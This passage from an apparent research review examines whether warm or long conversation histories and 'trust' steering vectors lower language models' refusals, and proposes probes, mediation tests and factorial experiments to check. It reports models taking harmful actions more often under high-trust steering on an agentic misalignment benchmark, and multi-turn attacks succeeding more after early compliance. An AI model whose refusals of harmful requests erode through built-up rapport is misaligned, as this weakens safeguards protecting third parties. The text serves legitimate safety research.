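The vector researchers find depends heavily on the examples they contrast. Zhong and Li's compliant persona vector and refusal direction both separate answering from refusing, yet their cosine was only −0.18 or −0.28, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Zhong and Li found the persona vector by changing the assistant's instructions and keeping the questions the same, and the refusal direction by changing the requests and keeping the instructions the same.

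The paper describes the two vectors as approximately perpendicular in the main text and "anti-correlated" in an appendix. Both descriptions are defensible. The cosine between the vectors was negative at nearly every layer, reaching −0.34 in Qwen's late layers, while cosines with a random direction stayed below 0.05 in size. But a random direction is an easy baseline to exceed. In the OLMo-3 model discussed earlier, activity just before the reply occupied so few dimensions that unrelated directions often had larger cosines than these.

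Zhong and Li argue that the small cosine rules out direct cancellation, in which the persona vector lowers refusals by subtracting from the refusal signal. That doesn't quite follow, because the amount subtracted also depends on the vector's length. Adding a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the score along the refusal direction by 1.8, which could be enough if the scores of harmful and harmless requests differ by only 2. Zhong and Li could have tested this by removing the part of the persona vector that opposes the refusal direction and adding the rest, but they don't report doing so.

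The cosines from Lasnier and colleagues are the smallest, with averages within 0.02 of zero and no single layer above 0.11 in absolute value. Their training method may explain much of this. A difference-in-means direction follows actual differences between activations, but a vector trained to change replies can lie mostly outside the part of the space that ordinary activations occupy. It would then be nearly perpendicular to almost any direction computed from averages, including one for trust. Computing a difference-in-means trust direction from the same conversations and comparing it with the trained vectors would test this. If that cosine were also near zero, the low cosine with refusal would be very weak evidence that trust and refusal are separate directions.

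The studies also differ in the models and tokens they used. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Llama 2 and took activations at the answer to a multiple-choice question. Zhong and Li used newer models and the last token before the reply, and Lasnier and colleagues trained their vectors on whole messages. Even for refusal alone, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that the most effective vector came from a different layer and a different token in each of three models. The cosine between a trust vector and a refusal vector therefore depends on which of many possible refusal vectors a researcher chooses.

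### How perpendicular directions can change the same behaviour

Suppose one layer holds two numbers, one for trust in the user and one for how harmful the request looks. The trust direction is (1, 0) and the harm direction is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. A later layer subtracts trust from harm, and the model refuses if the result is above 2.

| Change at the earlier layer | Trust | Harm | Harm minus trust | Reply |
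|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 | Refusal |
| Raise trust by 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Answer |
| Lower harm by 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Answer |

Raising trust has the same effect as lowering harm because the later layer combines them into one number. A researcher who measured only the cosine at the earlier layer would conclude that trust is unrelated to refusal.

The cosine could also be 0 if trust and refusal used separate mechanisms. In a second model, the later layer could ignore trust, while trust made words of apology less likely at the very end. Raising trust would again turn a refusal into an answer. To distinguish the two models, a researcher could raise trust while holding the later layer's result at 3. The first model would go back to refusing, and the second would still answer.

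Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened another perpendicular to it, so real models do combine perpendicular signals. They found better evidence of separate mechanisms among directions that passed a stricter test of independence. Removing several of these together weakened refusal more than removing fewer, as one would expect if each controlled a different part of refusal. None of the four studies in the first table applied this stricter test to trust or persona vectors.

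Steering vectors added at different layers can also have similar effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector at any layer except the final one shifted the final layer in a similar direction.

Mathematically, too, behaviour doesn't determine a single vector. Treating later layers as approximately linear, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if changes along at least one direction don't affect those layers' output, infinitely many different vectors have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), even though the cosine between them is only 0.2.

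There may be few good alternative vectors. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* also trained three mutually perpendicular vectors for the same task, and each new one worked less well than the one before. But an earlier informal experiment found many perpendicular vectors that produced much the same behaviour, so the number of good alternatives probably depends on the task and the training method.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that a right angle between two directions doesn't determine whether the readings along them are statistically independent. On a globe, the axis through the poles is perpendicular to any axis through the equator, but a point near the North Pole must have a reading close to zero along every equatorial axis, so knowing one reading narrows down the others. Similarly, a model's trust and refusal readings could rise and fall together across conversations even if the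 two directions had a cosine of 0.

A high cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't prove that they have the same effect on a model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. In one Qwen model, the cosines between vectors from different datasets were 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with these vectors did not change the model's behaviour.

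### Comparing what the vectors do

The effects of steering are better evidence than cosines, which are so inconclusive. Lasnier and colleagues steered three small models along a refusal direction and a sycophancy direction, then compared the effects with those of their trust vectors on the same safety benchmarks.

Steering along the refusal direction mostly damaged the models' ability to complete tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored 68.6 out of 100 on AgentHarm's harmless tasks without steering, but only 27.4 with strong steering one way and 4.8 with strong steering the other way. At the lowest trust setting, it still scored 54.0. Refusal steering also reduced harmful behaviour both ways, whereas a real refusal control should reduce it one way and increase it the other. A model that can no longer complete tasks will do less harm whichever way it is steered.

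Sycophancy steering changed most scores by less than 5 points. The trust vectors had a much larger effect on the Agentic Misalignment benchmark, where Qwen3.5-9B took harmful actions in 1.7 per cent of runs at the lowest trust setting and 33.7 per cent at the highest. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that neither refusal nor sycophancy explains the effects of their trust vectors.

The comparison was uneven, though. The researchers added the refusal and sycophancy directions, which came from averages, at a single layer while the model wrote its reply, but they added the trained trust vectors at every layer.

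They also trained a trust vector for only one layer, which had a similar but weaker effect than the full set. In Qwen3.5-9B, the lowest trust setting cut harmful actions from 21.0 to 14.7 per cent with the single-layer vector, compared with 1.7 per cent with the full set. The single-layer drop of about 6 points is close to the changes of up to 5 points typical of sycophancy steering. Much of the apparent gap between trust and sycophancy could therefore come from steering more layers.

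They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, the model in which trust steering changed refusals by far the most. Nobody has reported whether its trust vectors overlap with refusal or whether refusal steering would have similar effects on it.

The main evidence that trust differs from refusal is that both replies in each training pair help the user, and that a refusal direction would not obviously make an assistant accept a bolt's new tightening torque without asking for the updated sheet.

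### Removing the overlap

The informal blog-post project tested the overlap more directly. Its author removed the part of the trust vector that lay along a compliance vector, which is the refusal direction reversed, and the trust vector still worked about as well. So at the layer where the author added it, the trust vector's effect did not depend on overlap with that compliance vector.

The author also tried subtracting the trust and compliance vectors on 100 harmless requests written to resemble attacks. Subtracting the compliance vector made the models refuse many more of them, while subtracting the trust vectors left the refusal rate closer to normal, especially in the larger model. If the trust vectors represented only compliance, subtracting them should also have caused many more refusals.

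Neither result shows that trust bypasses the refusal mechanism. The author removed the trust vector's overlap with only one refusal vector, but a model can have several refusal directions, and the rest of the trust vector could overlap with the others. It could also reduce the refusal signal in later layers, as raising trust does in the toy model.

### Whether there is one trust representation

Lasnier and colleagues trained one set of trust vectors for the user's message and another for the assistant's reply, and the two sets were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine was only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose refusals changed most. If the model had a single trust direction, different ways of finding it should give similar vectors. However, the researchers compared averages over all layers, which could hide similarities at individual layers.

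They conclude that the model represents trust differently in the two places. But the two sets of vectors could also be different stages of one process, if steering the user's message shifts the later activations along the reply vectors. They don't report whether it does. It may also be that neither set matches anything the model normally uses, and both push later layers towards the same kind of reply.

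The vectors aren't arbitrary, though. In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors trained on different languages were much more alike than the vectors for the user's message and the assistant's reply, which had a cosine of only 0.14. The vector therefore seems to depend much more on where it acts than on the language. The trust vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the average activation in each language, so their similarity across languages doesn't come from a direction shared by all of the model's activations. It may partly reflect the training data, since the conversations were translations of each other.

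We also can't tell from behaviour how the trust signal is spread over layers. Lasnier and colleagues trained versions of the Qwen vectors with a penalty for using many layers. For the user's message, this cut the effective number of layers from about 28 to 12 with little loss of effect, so some of the layers that the original vectors changed weren't needed.

Trust may also be too broad a concept for one direction. Lasnier and colleagues trained on situations involving ability, benevolence and integrity together, so their results don't show whether the three share a direction. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compared a language model's vector for one character's trust in another with its vectors for concepts from five theories of trust. Most of the cosines were positive. The cosine for benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' theory was negative, even though that theory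 treats benevolence as a reason to trust someone. The study concerns trust between characters, so it doesn't show how a model represents its own user.

A better candidate for a general trust direction would be the part that stays the same across different ways of extracting it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) presents a method that learns one part of a direction shared by several settings and a separate part for each. Applied to yes-or-no questions, full conversations and pairs of replies, it might separate trust from the "yes" that probably inflated the 2024 cosines. The method treats the shared and separate parts as perpendicular, which is a simplification, and researchers would still need to test whether the model uses the shared part.

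The current evidence supports the claim that several different vectors can change how far an assistant trusts its user, but not that they all act on one representation of trust. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the trust direction, since raising it reduces refusals. But a monitor that tracked only their user-message vectors could miss a change along their reply vectors, which affect reliance by a similar amount.

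## Experiments that would test a rapport mechanism

Three results would together show that rapport lowers refusals through an internal representation. First, refusals would have to fall when a history becomes warmer or longer-standing and nothing else changes. Second, a probe would have to detect the relationship rather than the length of the text. Third, refusals would have to return when researchers undo the change in the representation but leave the friendly conversation in place. None of the studies described so far has produced all three results, but researchers could get them from open models with existing methods. They could also test the first, which is purely behavioural, on closed models.

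### Choosing the requests

Most requests can't be used to test for an effect of rapport, because no conversation history would change whether the model refuses them. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gave a model system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) designed to make it more or less willing to answer, including one that placed it in a children's homework programme. These prompts hardly ever turned an answer into a refusal. An experiment that used only plainly harmless or plainly harmful requests could therefore miss a real effect of rapport.

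To find borderline requests, Jordan collected the benchmark prompts that a model had refused, set aside the openly harmful ones, and sent each of the rest four more times. A prompt qualified if the model refused it at least once and did something else at least once. Only 1.9 to 15.0 per cent of a model's refused prompts qualified, which left between 9 and 144 per model, so researchers would have to write most of their own. Requests like the office manager's are suitable because they sound slightly suspect but have an obvious legitimate use. They also keep the experiment from producing much that anyone could misuse.

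The refusal rate measured during this selection is a poor baseline. A request that the model refused in two of four trials may have a true refusal rate of 20 per cent, and a later fall towards that rate would look like an effect of the history. Researchers should measure the baseline again during the experiment, as Jordan did for the 60 requests in the main study.

The office manager's earlier messages should be about something unrelated to her office, such as growing tomatoes, so that they don't explain her request. The model should also have the same tools in every condition, because *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused harmful tasks less often when they had tools to call.

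### Crossing tenure, warmth and trustworthiness

A factorial experiment varies several factors at once and tries every combination. With two levels for each of three factors, there would be eight kinds of history:

| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | The dates show that every message is from today | The dates spread the same messages over five months |
| Warmth | User and assistant are polite but neutral | They are affectionate, and the content is the same |
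| Evidence of trustworthiness | Nothing confirms or contradicts what the user says | Later messages confirm several of the user's claims |

All eight versions would cover the same topics in the same number of turns and nearly the same number of tokens. The assistant would grant the same earlier requests in each, and each would end with the same final request, word for word. Affectionate wording tends to be longer, so the versions without it would need neutral filler. The claims that later messages confirm should be unrelated to the final request. For example, the user might say that her greenhouse thermometer reads too high and later paste in readings that confirm it.

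Tenure, or how long the model has known the user, is the hardest factor to isolate. Changing the dates of past conversations varies tenure without changing the amount of text, but a model may pay little attention to dates. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that models called tools more often as the number of turns grew, whether or not the messages had timestamps. It suggests that models use the number of turns to estimate roughly how outdated earlier information is. A second version of the experiment should keep the dates and the total amount of text fixed and compare, for example, forty short exchanges with ten long ones. If only the number of turns matters, the model may be responding to the format of the conversation rather than to tenure.

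The warmth factor also makes both the user and the assistant affectionate, so their effects can't be separated. A follow-up could rewrite only the user's messages in some histories and only the assistant's replies in others. An effect that came mostly from the assistant's replies would point to the assistant's persona as the cause.

The experiment needs some conditions outside the eight, including the final request with no history, Jordan's neutral warm-up question, and context that isn't about the user. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users. Models tended to become more sycophantic, most of all when the context was a memory profile of the user, but some also became more sycophantic with synthetic context that came from no user. Comparing only with an empty prompt would have made both increases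 look like effects of knowing the user.

### Scripted or live conversations

Researchers could write the conversation histories in advance or have a simulated user talk to the model. Live conversations are more realistic but harder to interpret. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes two people randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. One, a therapist, soon steers the conversation back to civility, while the other, an internet troll, answers with an insult and makes it worse. The assignment is random, but how much rudeness each person meets depends partly on who they are. The same problem would arise if a simulated user were told to be friendly and the model replied freely. Some conversations would become much warmer than others, partly because of the model's own replies, and whatever made those replies warm might also make the model refuse less.

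Scripted conversations avoid this, but the model then reads replies it never wrote. That may not matter much. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed a published conversation to Gemma 3 27B as though the model had taken part, then held nearly the same conversation with it live. The model's internal representations changed in similar ways in both cases. The paper did not measure refusals, so the most important comparisons would still be worth repeating with live conversations.

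Two judges from other companies should label each final reply without seeing the history, as in Jordan's study. Here the judges could still infer the condition from the reply, since a model may open with an affectionate line after an affectionate conversation. Removing greetings and endearments before judging would help.

### How many trials

Suppose one condition produces refusals 10 per cent of the time and another 15 per cent. The number of trials needed in each is roughly

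$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.0025} \approx 682.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A slightly more accurate formula gives 686, so about 690 trials per arm is a reasonable target.

The factorial design tests warmth, tenure and trustworthiness with the same trials. Each level of warmth appears in four of the eight kinds of history, so 690 trials per level means about 173 of each kind, or roughly 1,380 in total. The experiment would need about four times as many trials to detect an interaction in which warmth lowers refusals by 5 points more for long-time users than for new ones.

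Requests that the model refuses about half the time may be more informative. Raising the refusal rate from 10 to 15 per cent multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.6. The same change in odds would raise a 50 per cent rate to 61 per cent, a difference that takes only about 300 trials per arm to detect.

These numbers assume independent trials, but repeated trials of the same request are not independent. Jordan found that most of the variation in effects between requests was real, so adding requests improved precision more than repeating them did. Suppose the effect of warmth varies between requests with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 69 requests, each sent ten times per arm, this variation alone gives a standard error of 15/√69, or 1.8 points. That is already the largest standard error that allows 80 per cent power to detect a 5-point effect (5/2.8 ≈ 1.8). With 690 requests, each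 sent once per arm, the variation contributes only 0.6 points. The chat histories should also vary, because eight versions of one chat about tomatoes would show only the effect of that chat.

### A probe for tenure

If tenure or warmth does change refusals, researchers can look for a representation of it. High probe accuracy alone would prove little, because a probe can learn a task without help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising them. They then defined

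$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe for identifying parts of speech scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model being probed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the same measure.

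*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because its control task uses random labels, which makes the task unnatural. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but would always get the same label in the control, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. High selectivity therefore suggests that a probe isn't just memorising, but it doesn't show that a tenure probe detects tenure rather than something that increases with it.

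A probe for user tenure needs a control for conversation length. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced a similar problem when they probed the activations of models reasoning step by step, because a probe could also predict the answer from position in the text. As one control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. A tenure experiment could likewise shuffle labels among conversations of equal length, which would preserve only the link between label and length. Suppose familiar users account for 90 per cent of the long conversations in a dataset and 10 per cent of the short ones. A probe that uses only length would score 90 per cent on either the real or the shuffled labels. If a probe trained on the real labels scored 93 per cent, only 3 points would come from anything besides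 length.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe only on questions that were not in its training data, because activations from the same piece of reasoning closely resemble each other. A tenure probe needs the same precaution, with no conversation appearing in both the training and test sets. Otherwise it could score well by matching activations from the tomato chat to the label that chat had in training.

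### Testing the probe across formats

A stronger test is whether the probe works when the same fact arrives in a different form:

| Format | Familiar user | New user |
|---|---|---|
| Long chat | Messages dated over five months | The same messages, all dated today |
| Stored memories | A few notes dated over five months | The same notes, all dated today |
| One-line statement | A line saying they have talked for five months | A line saying this is their first conversation |

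Researchers could train the probe on two formats and test it on the third. Length could not explain success, since it is the same in both columns, but the probe might detect any mention of a long period. Some conversations with new users should therefore include a statement that the user has grown tomatoes for five months, or that her brother has used another assistant for that long.

A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret. Holmov and colleagues' probes did badly when moved from stated cues to natural text, although the models had inferred the attribute in both. The model might also represent tenure differently in each format, or not represent it at all. If refusals fell equally in all three formats but no probe transferred, the probe would be the more likely cause.

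The choice of token also affects probe accuracy. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first read activations at a fixed line break just before the reply, where the best probe reached about 93 per cent accuracy. Moving to the last token of the text itself raised this to 99.2 per cent. In the factorial experiment, a probe could read the last token of the final request, which is the same in every condition, so any difference there must come from the history.

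The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that separated true answers from false ones, then followed it through a conversation in which an assistant came to claim consciousness. For questions about that topic, the direction reversed, so true answers scored as false and vice versa. General science questions were largely unaffected. The reversal happened even though the researchers had taken the precaution of training the direction on examples where the model was instructed to answer everything wrongly. The change was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one, so a check on a small model might miss it.

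A familiarity probe trained on short chats could fail in long ones. *Don't Ask* (2026) shows how to check for this. Its probes measured states such as interest and focus over ten turns, and their scores changed most between the first and second turns. The study therefore repeated its validity test on only turns two to ten, using conversations in which the model was instructed to be at one extreme of a state or the other. The probes still distinguished the extremes in 31 of 32 cases, though two of the four probes became somewhat less sensitive. A familiarity probe should pass a similar test at every conversation length in the experiment.

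### Replacing the familiarity component

The probe can't show whether refusals depend on the information it detects. To test this, researchers need causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to gender bias in GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Given "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a higher probability than "he" as the next word, and changing "nurse" to "man" reversed this. They then set individual neurons or attention heads to the values they would have had under the other wording, to measure how much of the reversal passed through each.

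The equivalent test for rapport starts with pairs of conversations that differ only in warmth. Write $R(h, m)$ for the refusal rate after history $h$ when the familiarity component has the value it takes after history $m$, where each can be warm ($w$) or cold ($c$). Then

$$\text{total effect} = R(w,w) - R(c,c),$$
$$\text{indirect effect} = R(w,w) - R(w,c),$$
$$\text{direct effect} = R(w,c) - R(c,c).$$

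Suppose the model refuses 80 per cent of requests after cold conversations and 60 per cent after warm ones. When researchers keep the warm conversation but set the component to its cold value, the model refuses 75 per cent. The total effect is −20 points, the indirect effect is 60 − 75 = −15 and the direct effect is 75 − 80 = −5, so three-quarters of the fall in refusals passes through the component. With 690 independent trials per condition, the 95 per cent interval would run from a fall of about 10 points to one of 20 for the indirect effect, and from about 1 to 9 for the direct effect.

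The reverse replacement puts the warm value into the cold conversation. If this lowered refusals only from 80 to 72 per cent, the component would account for 15 points in a warm conversation but 8 in a cold one, so its effect would depend partly on something else that warmth brings. Vig and colleagues used this reverse version as their indirect effect. Adding it to the direct effect gives −13 here, not the total of −20. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that under Vig's definition the two parts are guaranteed to add up to the total only if the model is linear. Under the definitions above, which keep the changed input, they always do. Running both replacements tests whether the component is necessary and sufficient for the effect.

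To make the replacement, researchers change the activation only along the familiarity direction $\hat{d}$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_w + \big(x_c \cdot \hat{d} - x_w \cdot \hat{d}\big)\,\hat{d}.$$

In the toy model from the start, $\hat{d}$ was (0.6, 0.8). Familiar user B had the activation (6, 5) and a score of 7.6, while stranger A had (1, 1) and a score of 1.4. Lowering user B's score to the stranger's 1.4 changes B's activation to (2.28, 0.04) and leaves the component perpendicular to $\hat{d}$ unchanged.

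### Where and how much to replace

The two histories contain different words, so their tokens don't line up. The final request is identical in both, so it is the natural place for the replacement. But later layers can still attend to the affectionate messages and rebuild the signal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair, in which later parts of a language model can compensate for an intervention. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the replacement at each later layer and as the model writes its reply. If they changed only one layer, they could underestimate the indirect effect.

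Researchers must limit the familiarity component to one or a few dimensions and find it in conversations other than the ones they test. If they used the whole difference between a warm activation and its cold partner, replacing it would turn the warm activation into the cold one, and refusals would return even if the difference had nothing to do with familiarity.

A familiarity component averaged over other conversations may capture too little of what affects refusals in a given one. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to give only the answer, turning one activation towards that direction raised its accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent, though the model then often wrote a few short steps first. When they averaged these directions over a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent. Yan and colleagues also found that averages keep only a small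 part of a demographic cue's effect in a given conversation. If replacing an average familiarity component left refusals unchanged, a larger component that varied between conversations could still affect them. Researchers should gradually increase the number of dimensions they replace and compare each result with that of replacing a component of the same size that is unrelated to familiarity, such as one for topic.

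The component may also encode whether the assistant complies. To reduce this problem, the researchers could build it from conversations in which the assistant gives every user the same kind of final reply, as in the dataset where it refused everyone. They should then repeat the replacement with a persona component and a harmfulness component.

### Controls for the replacement

The intervention needs several controls:

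- Random directions should move the activations as far as the real replacement does, unlike in Zhong and Li's weaker control. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, uses random directions of matched size. It also generates the unmodified replies again under identical settings, so that ordinary variation between runs doesn't count as an effect.
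- Swapping the component between two warm conversations should leave refusals about the same. If it raises them, the intervention itself is doing something.
- No shift should be larger than the difference between real warm and cold conversations. A bigger push might show what the model can do, but not what rapport does.
- A separate copy of each conversation should ask whether the request could cause harm, and a probe should read the harmfulness direction. This shows whether the history changed how the model classifies the request or only what it does about it.
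- Judges should count incoherent replies separately from refusals and answers, and the modified model should still perform well on ordinary tasks. Lasnier and colleagues ran four tests of general ability, and average scores stayed within 2.7 points of normal at their milder trust settings.

### When patching gives the right answer for the wrong reason

Activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another, can mislead even when each value is natural by itself. In the toy example, (2.28, 0.04) combines parts of two real activations but matches neither. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can switch on pathways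 that the model never normally uses, and these may happen to produce the answer the researcher expected.

Measuring how far the new activation lies from natural ones can miss interventions that succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this kind of check, flagging any activation more than two units away on a scale that allows for how natural activations vary. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested the approach by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all of the ordinary test prompts and became active only when an intervention produced unusual activity. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on the planted pathways, because those interventions tended to lie closer to natural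 activations than the ones that succeeded without the pathways.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later neurons. They forced these neurons to stay within their natural range and checked whether the intervention still had its effect. The test separated real from false successes well when the pathway pushed single neurons outside that range, with AUCs from 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models, so an intervention can pass the test and still be a false success.

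Vectors trained to produce a behaviour carry the greatest risk of working through unusual pathways. On the same task, when the more visible kinds of pathway were present during training, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes from such optimised interventions ran mainly through them. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but in Qwen2.5 7B, about 30 per cent of the successes of one restricted kind of optimised intervention, on a grammar task, depended on unusual later activity. Trained vectors are therefore a poor choice for a mediation test, even though they steer better. Components from simple averages steer less strongly but are less likely to depend on such pathways. A result found with both would be more convincing than one found with either alone.

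Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering intervention could change behaviour in opposite ways at different points in one conversation. A steering result from the first message therefore doesn't show what the same intervention would do at the fortieth turn.

### What each explanation predicts

At least five explanations could account for lower refusals after a friendly history. The table shows what each predicts if it is the only one at work:

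| Explanation | What should lower refusals most | If a new user takes over | Giving the familiarity component its cold value | The model's rating of the request's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User representation | Signs that this user is reliable or well-meaning | Refusals return | Refusals return | Probably falls |
| Assistant persona | Warm or compliant replies by the assistant | Refusals stay low | Little change, unless the component includes the persona | May stay the same |
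| Charitable reading of the request | Facts that suggest an innocent purpose | Depends on whether the facts still apply | Little change | Falls |
| Context length | More text, whatever it contains | Refusals stay low | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Consistency with earlier compliance | Earlier borderline requests that the assistant granted | Refusals stay low | Little change | Probably stays the same |

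The first and third explanations may be stages of one process, because a good opinion of the user can also lead to a charitable reading of the request. The tomato histories help to separate them because they contain evidence about the user but no reason to open a filing cabinet. If refusals fell only after histories about office work, facts about the request would be enough to explain the effect.

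Consistency needs a separate experiment. Jordan suggests that models tend to keep complying or refusing as they did in their previous reply, and cites an observational result from Singhania and colleagues (2025), in which multi-turn attacks eventually succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time when the model refused at the start and 54.7 per cent otherwise. Attacks that begin with a refusal may be more blatant, so the gap may overstate the effect. A cleaner test would keep the user's messages the same and vary only whether the assistant grants or declines some borderline requests. Crossing this with the user's warmth would show whether a friendly user still gets more help when the assistant has just turned her down.

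If the explanations are all partly right, replacing the familiarity component would restore some refusals, removing the earlier granted requests would restore others, and the direct effect would stay well above zero.

### What outsiders can test on closed models

The factorial experiment only requires sending prompts and reading replies, so outsiders can run it on any model with a public interface. They can also announce a new user partway through, swap one side of the conversation, or ask the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the request could cause harm. The interface may not include the company's own memory feature, but researchers can put similar notes in the prompt.

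Companies can change a closed model without notice, and only one of Jordan's nine models was a fixed version. Experimenters should therefore run the conditions in mixed order over the same days, so that an update affects all of them equally. Some companies also block requests with a separate classifier before the model answers. Jordan recorded these blocks separately because no change in the conversation could affect them, and a study of rapport should do the same.

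Probes, steering and the replacement test all require access to activations, which only the developer can provide for closed models. Without that access, behavioural tests can still rule out some explanations. If warmth lowers refusals when length, topic and earlier compliance are held fixed, neither context length nor consistency can explain the result. If refusals return as soon as a new user takes over, a lasting persona is an unlikely explanation. But a model that represents its relationship with the user could behave the same in every test as one that represents only the user's good character.
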